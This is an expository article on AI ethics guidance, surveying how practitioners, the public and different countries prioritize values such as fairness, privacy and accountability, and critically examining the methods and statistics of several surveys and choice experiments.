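# Value differences between groups and the reception of AI ethics guidance

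## AI ethics guidance and the ways people's values can differ

AI ethics guidance is any document or tool intended to guide people to build or use artificial intelligence ethically. Companies, governments, universities, charities and professional bodies have published hundreds of such documents, most of them since 2016, and the same few values recur: fairness, privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and autonomy. Critics have complained for nearly as long that the guidance changes little. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines and asked whether they affect decisions in AI development. Hagendorff's answer was "No, most often not", based on theoretical argument rather than observation of people making decisions.

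If the critics are right, there are several possible reasons. The people who read the guidance may not share the values of the people who wrote it, or may use the same words but mean different things by them. They may also agree with all of the guidance but be under pressure from their employer to release a product quickly.

### Guidelines, codes, checklists and toolkits

AI ethics guidelines state values or principles, usually without a procedure for applying them. Those in Hagendorff's comparison ranged from 75 words (Microsoft) to 108,092 words (the engineers' association IEEE). *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), a review of 200 such documents, quotes a typical line from the guideline *ARCC*: "Explain the decisions assisted/made by AI systems when appropriate." Few people would object to that, but a bank that uses software to score loan applicants would still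 have to work out when an explanation is appropriate, who should get it and how much it should reveal.

A code is closer to a rulebook for a particular group, such as the members of a profession or the staff of one company. For example, the UK's health department has issued a code of conduct for data-driven health technology. A checklist is a series of questions or items that a team works through. A well-known one is the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which is meant to put the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines into practice. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that the list ties the word "accountability" to fairly concrete things, including processes that outsiders can audit and ways for people to seek redress.

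A toolkit is a set of materials, software or exercises that helps people apply ethical principles in their work. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, keeps an online *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. One entry from August 2026 describes a toolkit that "turns responsible-AI principles into runnable release workflows" and covers testing, human review and the decision to release a product. Only people who work on software releases would know how to use it.

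*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found 938 of these tools in the OECD catalogue in July 2025. The OECD sorts them into technical tools (such as software that measures bias), procedural tools (checklists, template policies and documentation standards) and educational tools (such as courses). Educational tools are the rarest. The total calls for some caution because the OECD also adds popular software projects automatically from the code-sharing site GitHub. A project can enter the catalogue because many programmers like it, whether or not anyone has used it to settle an ethical question.

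The most prominent international texts are the recommendations on AI from the OECD and from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Golpayegani and colleagues note that both are non-binding and address governments, although UNESCO also offers guidance to companies. Neither was written for programmers, and whatever the analyst at the bank hears of them will mostly have come through several other people.

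### The same words in 84 documents

The best-known survey of AI ethics guidance, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), is now dated. They collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI and sorted the contents by hand into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six were beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). Although no principle appeared in every document, they described an emerging global convergence on the top five, which is the finding people usually cite.

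The documents covered less of the world than the word "global" suggests. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of them, and none came from Africa or South America, apart from those issued by international organisations. The reviewers included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, according to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Most issuers were institutions with money and staff, most often companies (19) and government agencies (18). Of the documents, 27 addressed several audiences, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, 13 named no audience, and only three specifically addressed developers or designers.

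The amount of convergence also depends on how reviewers group the principles. Jobin and colleagues put non-discrimination, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision, redress and much else under "justice and fairness". Suppose one bank only tests its loan software for racial bias, and another only gives every rejected applicant an appeal. Guidelines describing either policy would count as supporting fairness. Other reviewers, using different documents and headings, found different amounts of agreement. A table in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) puts the number of converging principles anywhere from three to ten.

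Jobin and colleagues devote half of their paper to differences between the documents they reviewed. The documents differed over what the principles mean, why they matter, which issues and people they cover, and how to carry them out. On transparency, some recommended that companies disclose source code, others the limits of the system, and others their investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The documents also did not settle what to do when principles conflict. For example, larger and more varied datasets may make a system less biased, but gathering them can conflict with giving people control over their own data.

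Later, larger counts produced much the same results. Corrêa and colleagues gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 groups of principles, with the familiar ones the most common. Of these documents, 96% set out norms and 2% included practical tools for meeting them. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, another analysis of 200 guidelines, reports transparency in 82.5%, reliability in 78% and fairness in 75.5%, compared with 19.5% for labour rights and 6% for children's rights.

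In the documents collected by Corrêa and colleagues, government bodies mentioned transparency most often (89.5% of their documents), companies reliability (87.5%), and civil society groups fairness (88.2%). These counts of mentions don't rank each group's values, because an organisation can mention a principle without committing to it.

The largest of these studies, *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024), analysed the wording of 436 English-language charters and manifestos and found three main vocabularies: technical, regulatory, and business and innovation. "Transparency" and "trust" had spread through all three, so these words no longer help to tell one type of author from another. Word counts cannot establish what each author meant, but they do show that engineers, lawyers and executives use the same term alongside quite different words. Researchers also measure the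 terms in many different ways. The review *Measuring What Matters* (2025) collected 791 separate measures from 257 papers for the eleven principles on the 2019 list.

### Priority, meaning and recognition

Loan scoring is a useful example for separating the ways two people can differ over a value. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) used it in a survey for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. In their scenario, a bank's AI system scans applicants' data to predict who will repay, and the bank automatically rejects thousands of applications based on those predictions. Suppose this bank has a guideline that calls for fairness and privacy.

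People can understand values in the same way but prioritize them differently. For example, a bank that wants to check whether its system treats ethnic groups equally may need to record applicants' ethnicity, which it has so far avoided. Two analysts can agree on what fairness and privacy mean, and on how much the check would reduce applicants' privacy, but still disagree about collecting the data because one gives more weight to fairness and the other to privacy.

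A difference in meaning arises when two people endorse the same word but understand it differently. Corrêa and colleagues found a policy paper that linked fairness to AI that "provides socio-economic opportunities for all", and a set of principles from New Zealand in which fairness meant that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". The first definition gives a bank a reason to lend to people whom banks have usually shut out, while the second gives it a reason to make sure that nobody is wrongly refused. A lending system could meet one definition and fail the other, though supporters of both would sincerely say that fairness matters a great deal to them.

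In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied the files in which developers write instructions for AI coding agents, programs that write and change software on their own. Instructions about fairness mostly concerned accessibility and translation into other languages. Transparency meant that the agent should explain its work and report it honestly to the developers. End users and society, whom public frameworks mainly aim to protect, appeared much less often in the files.

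A difference in recognition arises when one person sees an ethical problem where another sees a technical or business matter, or no issue at all. If the loan system uses postcodes, the data scientist sees a variable that improves the prediction, a housing campaigner sees a stand-in for race, and the head of lending sees a lower default rate. The data scientist may care about fairness as much as the campaigner does, but not notice that using postcodes raises a question of fairness.

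Distinguishing these differences is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. A more precise definition of fairness may help the people who were using the word in two senses, but it does not help the two analysts who already agreed on the definition or the data scientist who did not think to look it up.

### From the author's intention to the reader's action

Guidance has to get through several steps before it changes a loan decision, and it can fail at any of them.

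1. The analyst has to notice the guidance. Somebody who gives ethics low priority may never open the document, but then plenty of people never open documents.
2. The analyst has to see that it applies to the task at hand. Differences in recognition interfere here. If the postcode looks like a purely statistical choice, a page on fairness is about something else.
3. The analyst has to interpret it. Differences in meaning come in at this point, and they are hard to spot, because the analyst may follow the guideline conscientiously in a sense that its authors never intended.
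4. The analyst has to settle conflicts between values, such as fairness against privacy or either one against accuracy. Most guidelines leave the weighing open, so the reader's own priorities fill the gap.
5. The analyst has to be able to act, which takes time, skill, data and usually permission. No difference in values need be involved. The analyst may want exactly what the authors want and have no authority to delay the launch.

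People do not take the steps in such neat order. Someone who already knows that management will not pay for changes may stop looking for problems, and their lack of power then looks like a failure to recognize those problems.

The subject is hard because these failures all look the same from outside: the bank had a guideline and the system went live unchanged. Anyone who blames values has to show at which step the guidance failed, and has to rule out the last step. There is evidence for more than one cause. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 100 AI practitioners, most of whom were familiar with AI ethics, which found that differing interpretations and limited knowledge of AI both made AI ethics harder to apply. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work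 but felt pressure to put performance and innovation first.

### How researchers measure values

Most evidence about what people value consists of stated priorities, which are what people say they value when asked. Revealed priorities are those that show in their choices or their work. The two can differ, and every method of measuring them misses something.

Rating scales are the simplest way to measure how important people consider different values. Jakesch and colleagues asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how important a value was in a given situation. Ratings are easy to collect from large numbers of people, but respondents can mark everything as very important without having to choose between values. People also differ in how readily they use the top of a scale, so a gap between two groups' averages may partly reflect answering habits.

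Every respondent to the survey could see a short explanation of each value, for example that a fair system "treats all people equally". This is sensible for comparing priorities, because everyone rates roughly the same thing, but it meant the survey could not detect differences in what respondents took the values to mean. The researchers learned in pilot tests that participants did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence" well, and replaced those terms with "safety" and "social good". Both discarded terms are among the eleven principles of the 2019 review.

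Forced choices make respondents prioritize even if they want everything. In the same survey, people picked the five most important of twelve values, then judged conflicts between values, such as whether developers should collect more sensitive data to make predictions more accurate. Their answers show which values they prefer but not how strongly they hold them, because someone who cares intensely about all twelve and someone who barely cares about any can pick the same five.

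A discrete choice experiment, a technique from econometrics and marketing, is less direct. Participants choose repeatedly between descriptions of products whose features vary, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much weight each feature carried. Carroll and colleagues ran one with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia, using the eleven principles as the features. Because participants don't have to state a ranking, it is harder for them to give the respectable answer. But the products are imaginary and nobody pays for them, and the result depends on how the researchers describe each principle.

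Interviews are better suited to studying differences in meaning, because people can explain in their own words what they mean by privacy. They can also reveal differences in recognition if the interviewer describes the loan system and waits to see whether anyone brings up fairness. An interviewer who opens by asking about ethics has already signalled that the system raises an ethical issue. Interview samples are usually small, and people at work have reasons to sound responsible.

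Records of work are produced without an interviewer. Gao and colleagues used AI models to classify 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 software projects, checked samples of the results by hand, and found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of the files. The developers wrote these instructions to get a job done, and the files don't record their motives. Gao and colleagues warn that an instruction matching an ethical principle may only reflect good engineering practice. A rule that a human must approve each change, for example, would be sensible even if nobody on the project had ever thought about accountability. An omission is just as hard to interpret, because a developer who wrote nothing about fairness may not value it, may not have seen that it was at stake, or may have had a manager who said to leave it out.

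## Whether AI practitioners rank values differently from the US public

AI ethics guidance usually has to pass through practitioners before it changes a product. If practitioners care less than other people about fairness or privacy, that could explain why so much guidance goes unused. In one of the few direct tests of this idea, Jakesch and colleagues asked AI practitioners and a cross-section of the US public the same questions. They concluded that practitioners consider responsible AI values less important than the public does and emphasize different ones. Their data give some support to both claims, but the differences are small and may partly reflect who answered the survey.

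### How the survey worked

The researchers adapted the Schwartz Value Survey, which psychologists have used in more than 60 countries to compare people's general values, and gave it to three groups. The first was 743 people whom the survey company Qualtrics recruited to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The second was 755 US crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for training AI models. The third was 175 AI practitioners. The researchers included crowdworkers because their work already feeds into the evaluation of AI systems, and because the researchers wanted to know whether crowdworkers' answers could stand in for the public's.

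Respondents chose from twelve values: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, dignity, inclusiveness, solidarity, social good and sustainability. Most of these came from published guidelines, but the researchers added performance because AI developers constantly use it to compare models and decide what to release.

After picking their five most important values for AI in general, respondents read about AI systems at four organizations: the bank that automatically rejects loan applicants, a clinic that predicts disease and adjusts patients' treatment, a marketing company that matches advertisements to web users, and a streaming company that recommends films. Respondents rated seven of the values and judged five conflicts between pairs of values, but each person rated each value for only one of the systems. Differences between systems, such as people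 caring more about fairness at a bank than at a streaming company, therefore come from comparing different people's answers. This is reasonable because the researchers randomized the order.

Before answering questions about a system, respondents had to identify what it did. The researchers dropped everyone who got this wrong more than once, which left 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. This is good practice, but it removed 31% of the public sample, compared with about 20% of each of the other groups. The original public sample of 743 people matched the census, but it may match less closely after these exclusions.

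### What each group chose

Safety was the public's clear favourite, with 76% putting it among their five values. More than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Someone picking five of the twelve values at random would include any given one 42% of the time. Crowdworkers chose accountability less often than the public but otherwise had similar preferences.

Practitioners spread their choices more widely than the public did. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often, and safety and performance less often. This is nearly the opposite of the stereotype that engineers care more than other people about whether a system works and less about whether it is fair. It also makes it harder to blame the failure of guidelines on practitioners' priorities. Fairness is one of the most common principles in published guidelines, while performance is not among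 the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found, so on these two values practitioners seem to be closer than the public to the people who write guidelines.

When respondents rated how important each value was for a particular system, practitioners gave lower ratings on average than the US public, even for fairness, which they were more likely to choose as a top value. Both results can be true, because someone who rates every value a little lower than another person does can still rank fairness higher among those values.

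### How large the differences are

Jakesch and colleagues used regression to separate the effect of being a practitioner from other differences between the groups. Regression estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the answer while holding the others constant. The factors included the system and the respondent's group, gender, race, age, education, politics and familiarity with machine learning. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point scale equals 0.25.

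The table gives some of their estimates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning one this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

| Value | Practitioners compared with the public | Women compared with men | Black respondents compared with white respondents | Streaming compared with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | −0.10* | 0.04* | 0.01 | −0.18* |
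| Transparency | −0.09* | 0.03* | 0.02 | −0.16* |
| Privacy | −0.08* | 0.04* | 0.05* | −0.08* |
| Fairness | −0.06* | 0.05* | 0.08* | −0.18* |
| Safety | −0.06* | 0.04* | 0.05* | −0.09* |
| Performance | −0.05 | 0.05* | 0.06* | −0.12* |
| Autonomy | 0.005 | 0.07* | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Practitioners rated five of the seven values significantly lower than the public did, by 0.06 to 0.10, which is less than half a step on the scale. For the bank, the model predicts that a white man from the public would rate accountability at 0.82 and that an otherwise identical practitioner would rate it at 0.72, still close to "very important" (0.75). A difference this small seems unlikely to make someone ignore a guideline about accountability that they would otherwise follow.

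Practitioners also differ a lot from each other, as do members of the public. For accountability, the typical spread of ratings around the model's predictions (the residual standard deviation) is 0.238, more than twice the gap between the groups. Suppose we pick a practitioner and a member of the public at random, alike in the other respects, and ask both about the same system. The practitioner's rating would be lower by 0.10 on average, but the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.238 × √2, or about 0.337. If ratings are roughly normal, the practitioner's rating would be lower about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap between the groups. The 62% is only a rough guide, because the real ratings come in five steps and bunch near the top, so many pairs would tie. But knowing that somebody works in AI clearly doesn't help much in predicting how important they think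 accountability is.

The system respondents were judging mattered more. They rated accountability and fairness 0.18 lower for film recommendations than for loans. By the same calculation, about 70% of the time, a person judging the streaming service would rate accountability lower than a similar person judging the bank would. All the factors together explained only 7% (autonomy) to 15% (performance) of the variation in ratings of each value. The rest was noise or came from factors that Jakesch and colleagues did not measure.

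The crowdworkers rated fairness 0.06 lower than the public did, a gap as large as the practitioners', and Jakesch and colleagues describe the crowdworkers' priorities as largely in line with the public's. By that standard, practitioners are also largely in line with the public on fairness, and their lower ratings of accountability, transparency and privacy are more noteworthy.

Answering habits could explain some of the remaining difference, if practitioners are more reluctant to choose "extremely important". Practitioners rated autonomy just as highly as the public did, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The public rated autonomy much lower than the other six values (the model's baseline is 0.62, compared with 0.77 to 0.83), so a reluctance to use the top of the scale would have made less difference there. The survey can't show whether practitioners care less about these values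 or are just more reluctant to give the top rating.

### When two values conflict

Asking people to choose between conflicting values tests their priorities better than asking them to rate each value. It is also closer to what practitioners face at work, where they may have to decide whether to collect another column of data rather than rate the importance of privacy in the abstract.

The three groups mostly agreed. Respondents in each preferred safety to autonomy and transparency, and across the four systems a majority preferred privacy to performance or fairness. Respondents were most divided, with the public split almost evenly, when fairness conflicted with performance, for example if treating everyone equally would make the bank's predictions less accurate.

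Jakesch and colleagues write that practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness before performance. Their regression, which accounts for politics, education and other factors, also estimates that practitioners lean towards fairness (−0.091, where negative numbers favour fairness), but the result is not statistically significant. Neither are the estimates for the other four conflicts between values. With only 140 practitioners, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, this part of the survey most resembles real decisions, and it provides the least evidence that practitioners have different priorities.

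The paper's text and its regression disagree about how crowdworkers weigh fairness against performance. The text describes them as less likely than the public to prioritize performance, but the regression estimate is +0.152 and highly significant, which means that they leaned towards performance. Other estimates confirm this reading of the sign. The estimates for the medical and streaming systems are positive, and the text reports that respondents preferred performance for both. The estimate for liberal politics is negative, and the text reports that liberals preferred fairness. The regression adjusts for respondents' backgrounds and the text may describe unadjusted answers, but it would be odd for the adjustment to reverse such a clear result. The sentence about crowdworkers is probably a mistake. This matters to anyone who wants to use crowdworkers as a cheap substitute for the public,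 because this is the only conflict on which the regression shows a difference between the two groups.

### Gender, race and politics

Women rated all seven values higher than men did, and Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did. The practitioner sample was 40% women and 2.2% Black (about three of 140 people), compared with 52% and 15% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these demographic differences account for about 15% of the gap between practitioners' lower ratings and the public's. They suggest that hiring more women and Black researchers might lead the field to pay more attention to responsible AI values, though by their estimate most of the gap would remain.

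Politics helps to explain why practitioners chose fairness more often. About 52% of them leaned liberal, twice the share in the public sample, and liberals across all respondents were more likely to favour fairness. According to Jakesch and colleagues, this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public in how they evaluated fairness. Practitioners' support for fairness may therefore reflect who chooses to work in AI, or who answers surveys about it, more than the work itself.

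The researchers also expected personal experience to matter, so they asked respondents whether they had experienced discrimination. Those who had were more likely than others to put fairness before privacy, but they did not rate fairness as more important and were no more likely to put it before performance. One possible reason is that the survey defined a fair system as one that "treats all people equally". Someone whom banks have turned away in the past may want the bank to make up for that, which is different from treating every applicant alike. The survey can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

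Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference to any of the ratings or conflicts. This is evidence against the idea that technical training itself makes people care less about ethics. Respondents familiar with user research, the study of how people use products, rated four of the seven values higher. Doing that work may make people more sympathetic to users, or sympathetic people may be more likely to go into it.

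### Who the practitioners were

Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 were recruited through internal mailing lists at a large technology company. The researchers used survey questions to check the practitioners' backgrounds but could not verify the answers. Nobody knows how well this group represents people who work in AI in the United States, let alone elsewhere.

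The people who see and answer a researcher's call on social media are probably more interested in responsible AI than the average engineer. If so, the survey may overstate how often practitioners choose fairness and understate how much lower than the public they rate responsible AI values in general. The public participants answered through a survey company, and almost a third of them failed the comprehension checks. Some of those who passed may still have clicked "extremely important" without much thought, which would make the practitioners look indifferent by comparison.

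A larger and more representative sample of practitioners would help, but few researchers have collected one. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that involved people working in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews and only 28 used surveys. Interviews are a poor way to estimate how many practitioners rank privacy above fairness because their samples are small. The evidence is also heavily American, with US participants in 130 of the studies and participants from Asia in nine.

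### Other surveys of practitioners

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries, who considered transparency, accountability and privacy the most critical principles. The American practitioners' ratings fell furthest below the public's on these same three values. The results are compatible because a group can put transparency first on its own list and still rate it lower than another group does. Khan and colleagues did not survey the public, so they can't show whether practitioners differ from it.

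One study of 99 people in 20 countries compared AI practitioners with lawmakers, who are among the people likely to write rules and guidance. The two groups' views were correlated overall but differed significantly on some principles, including fairness and freedom. This is only weak evidence because the sample averaged about five people per country.

The results of a much larger survey seem to contradict the American practitioners' enthusiasm for fairness. For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues emailed 8,000 randomly selected software developers at Microsoft in July 2025 and analysed answers from 860 of them. The developers chose the five most important of eight principles for AI tools, a format borrowed from Jakesch and colleagues. The most common choices were reliability and safety (85%), privacy and security (77%) and transparency (72%). Only 32% chose fairness,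 and the same share chose inclusiveness.

Because the developers had fewer options to choose from, these percentages are not directly comparable with those from the 2022 survey. Someone choosing five of eight principles at random would include fairness 62.5% of the time. The developers chose it about half as often, so they clearly gave it low priority.

The difference in sampling may explain part of this. A random selection of one company's developers likely includes many people who would not answer a call on Twitter about AI. However, only about 15% of the developers responded, and all of them worked for the same employer. Choudhuri and colleagues also based their list on that employer's responsible AI principles.

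The lists were also worded differently. The Microsoft list combined safety with reliability and privacy with security, which makes both pairs more attractive to someone who maintains software. It left out dignity and solidarity, and added "steerability" (the user's ability to redirect the tool) and "goal maintenance" (the tool's ability to keep to the user's aims). Terms that appeared on both lists could also differ in meaning. In the 2022 survey, accountability meant that somebody is responsible for the system's effects and that people can appeal. To the Microsoft developers, it meant provenance, the ability to trace where the AI's output came from and where it went wrong.

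The best explanation, however, is that the developers were answering as users. Choudhuri and colleagues asked what they wanted from AI tools that help with their own work, such as coding assistants. If a coding assistant calls a function that does not exist, the mistake wastes the developer's afternoon but doesn't affect a third party, such as a loan applicant. One developer explained that all the principles were important but "Right now, the basics aren't even done well". This developer was describing the tools of July 2025, and developers may have fewer such complaints about newer ones.

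The survey itself contains good evidence for this explanation. Developers answered separately for different kinds of work, and their interest in fairness varied with the work. In the model's estimates, an average developer had about a 17% chance of choosing fairness for writing and fixing code. The odds were three times as high for documentation, mentoring, communicating with clients and similar tasks, which corresponds to a chance of about 39%. Sampling and wording cannot easily account for that change, since the developers worked for the same company and chose from the same list. The change also fits what Jakesch and colleagues found when they moved from film recommendations to loans. People care more about fairness when they can see someone the system might treat unfairly.

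This doesn't show how the same 860 developers would answer if they were building the bank's loan system. They might rank fairness first, or they might still worry more about reliability out of habit. But the 32% doesn't mean that developers don't care whether AI treats people fairly.

### Why attitudes to AI are not rankings of values

Researchers have also compared what AI experts and the public think of AI in general, often with much larger samples. They have found wide gaps, but these don't prove that experts have different values, because a person's attitude to AI also depends on what they believe AI will do and how it will affect them. Two people may both think that a bank should above all avoid wrongly refusing loans. They will still disagree about using lending software if one believes that it makes fewer of these mistakes than loan officers and the other believes that it makes more.

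In the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written or presented for AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Expecting to benefit personally could by itself make experts more positive about AI, even if they held the same values as the public.

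The gap closed when the questions were about particular harms. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions, and about two-thirds of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The groups differed on some harms, especially job losses, with 56% of the public and 25% of experts highly concerned. That difference may reflect different forecasts, since 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 39% of experts.

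McClain and colleagues did not ask respondents to choose between reducing bias and protecting privacy, so equal concern doesn't prove equal priorities. The researchers also had no reliable profile of AI experts for weighting the answers, so the expert figures depend on who replied. For example, 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts, so a sample with more women would have been less optimistic. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector.

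O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London found much the same pattern in a larger and more international group. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), analyses a 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers who had published papers on AI. Of these researchers, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 government survey. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups most often selected disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups' opinions to differ markedly, and were surprised by how similar the groups' concerns were.

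The comparison is rough because it sets researchers in 92 countries against the public in one country a year earlier, and only 7.6% of the researchers invited took part. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue.

They also asked researchers to name their single biggest worry. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 4.5% named bias and 4.0% named privacy. These answers are weak evidence of how much researchers value fairness or privacy. A researcher may care a great deal about privacy and still name malicious use because it seems more likely or harder to prevent.

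Scientists who are optimistic about AI's benefits can also be concerned about its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

A study from RWTH Aachen University comes closest to measuring priorities, because the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to risks and benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues released it in 2024 as the preprint *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, and *AI & Society* published it in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. According to the preprint, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who worked on AI each judged 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". They rated how likely each development was, how risky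 it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating for risk was 19, compared with 35 for the public. For benefit, the experts' average was 15 and the public's was −5. Both groups' overall judgements were negative on average, but the experts' were milder (−4, compared with −20). In a regression analysis, benefit ratings predicted overall judgements about three times as strongly as risk ratings did among the experts, and about twice as strongly among the public.

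This looks like a real difference in priority, since it concerns how people weigh risks and benefits, not only how large they judge them to be. But the estimate has weaknesses. More than half of the 119 "experts" described their knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed rather than expert, and the researchers recruited many of them through their own contacts. The public's ratings of risk and benefit were also more strongly correlated (−0.64, compared with −0.30 for the experts), which makes their effects harder to separate. Finally, the weights apply to risk as a whole, so they don't distinguish a participant who fears losing a job from one who fears surveillance, although a guideline that protected one might do nothing for the other.

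## How priorities for AI differ between countries

The survey by Jakesch and colleagues covered only the United States, like much of the research on what people want from AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries. The OECD and UNESCO nevertheless recommend the same principles to governments everywhere. If people in different countries rank those principles differently, that could help explain why guidance written in one place is not adopted in another.

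The few existing comparisons find that priorities for AI differ between countries, but these priorities vary far more among people within each country. Some of the gaps between countries may come from how researchers recruited participants and translated the questions.

### A choice experiment in four countries

The discrete choice experiment by Carroll and colleagues is the most direct test. It had 829 participants: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. Each imagined an AI system that either helped to diagnose and treat them, assessed their application for a bank loan, or taught them. They then made 11 choices, each between two versions of the system. Each version displayed four of the eleven principles from the 2019 review, picked at random, with a few bullet points explaining each principle. Under privacy, for example, participants read that "User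 data is secure & protected".

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used a logit model. Each principle has a weight, and an option's score, V, is the sum of the weights of its four principles. The probability that someone chooses option A over option B is:

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's score pulls ahead. Software then finds the weights that best fit the choices people made. (The model also has a constant, which I leave out of the examples here, for any habit of picking the same side of the screen.)

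Carroll and colleagues coded a principle as 1 if an option displayed it and 0 if it did not. They fixed the weight of solidarity, the least popular principle, at zero. Every option displayed exactly four principles, so an option could include privacy only in place of another principle. Each weight therefore measures how much more people like a principle than they like solidarity.

The researchers also sorted participants into four segments according to their choices. Privacy had a weight of 1.57 in the segment that valued it most. Suppose two loan systems share three principles, but the fourth is privacy in one and solidarity, which has a weight of 0, in the other. The shared principles cancel out, so someone in this segment would choose the system with privacy with probability exp(1.57) / (exp(1.57) + 1) = 4.81 / 5.81, or 83%. In another segment, privacy had a weight of 0.24, which gives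 1.27 / 2.27, or 56%. The probability also depends on which principle privacy replaces. Trust has a weight of 0.53 in the first segment, so someone there would choose privacy over trust only 74% of the time.

Across all participants, privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Sustainability (0.016) was statistically indistinguishable from solidarity. These preferences were weak. By the same formula, people would choose a system with the four most popular principles over one with the four least popular only 64% of the time. On the paper's measure of fit, the model predicted people's choices 2.7% better than a coin toss.

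Carroll and colleagues argue that companies could use such results to decide which ethical features to build. But participants never saw a price or an error rate, and every system on offer had four ethical principles, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would accept a less accurate diagnosis in return for more privacy.

### What people in each country preferred

The table gives the overall weight of seven principles and how far each country's weight was above or below the average. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

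| Principle | Overall weight | United States | Germany | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | +0.027 | −0.008 | −0.153* | +0.135* |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | +0.051 | +0.042 | −0.083* | −0.010 |
| Transparency | 0.155 | −0.015 | +0.023 | −0.061 | +0.053 |
| Trust | 0.150 | +0.104* | −0.002 | −0.080* | −0.022 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.144 | −0.071 | +0.031 | −0.157* | +0.196* |
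| Responsibility | 0.124 | −0.010 | +0.024 | −0.073* | +0.059 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 | +0.067 | −0.033 | −0.075* | +0.041 |

German participants were close to the average on every principle, and Americans on every principle except trust. China and Australia were furthest apart. A Chinese participant would choose privacy over solidarity about 52% of the time (a privacy weight of 0.076), and an Australian about 59% (0.372). In China, justice and fairness ranked first (0.141), transparency second (0.126), and privacy fifth.

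All seven Chinese weights in the table are below average, so the low weight for privacy doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese participants cared less about it. In a logit model, a small weight can reflect either a weak preference or inconsistent answers. If one group answers more carelessly, all its weights shrink towards zero, even if its priorities are the same as everyone else's. Carroll and colleagues tested whether the countries differed and found that they did, but their test can't separate these two causes.

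The published weights allow a rough check. If Chinese participants had average priorities but gave noisier answers, each of their weights would be about half the overall weight. Their weights for privacy and non-maleficence are lower than that, and their weights for justice and transparency are higher, but each by less than two standard errors. Only the weight for freedom and autonomy is clearly outside that range. The study is therefore decent evidence that Chinese participants chose differently, but much weaker evidence that they ranked privacy lower than other people did.

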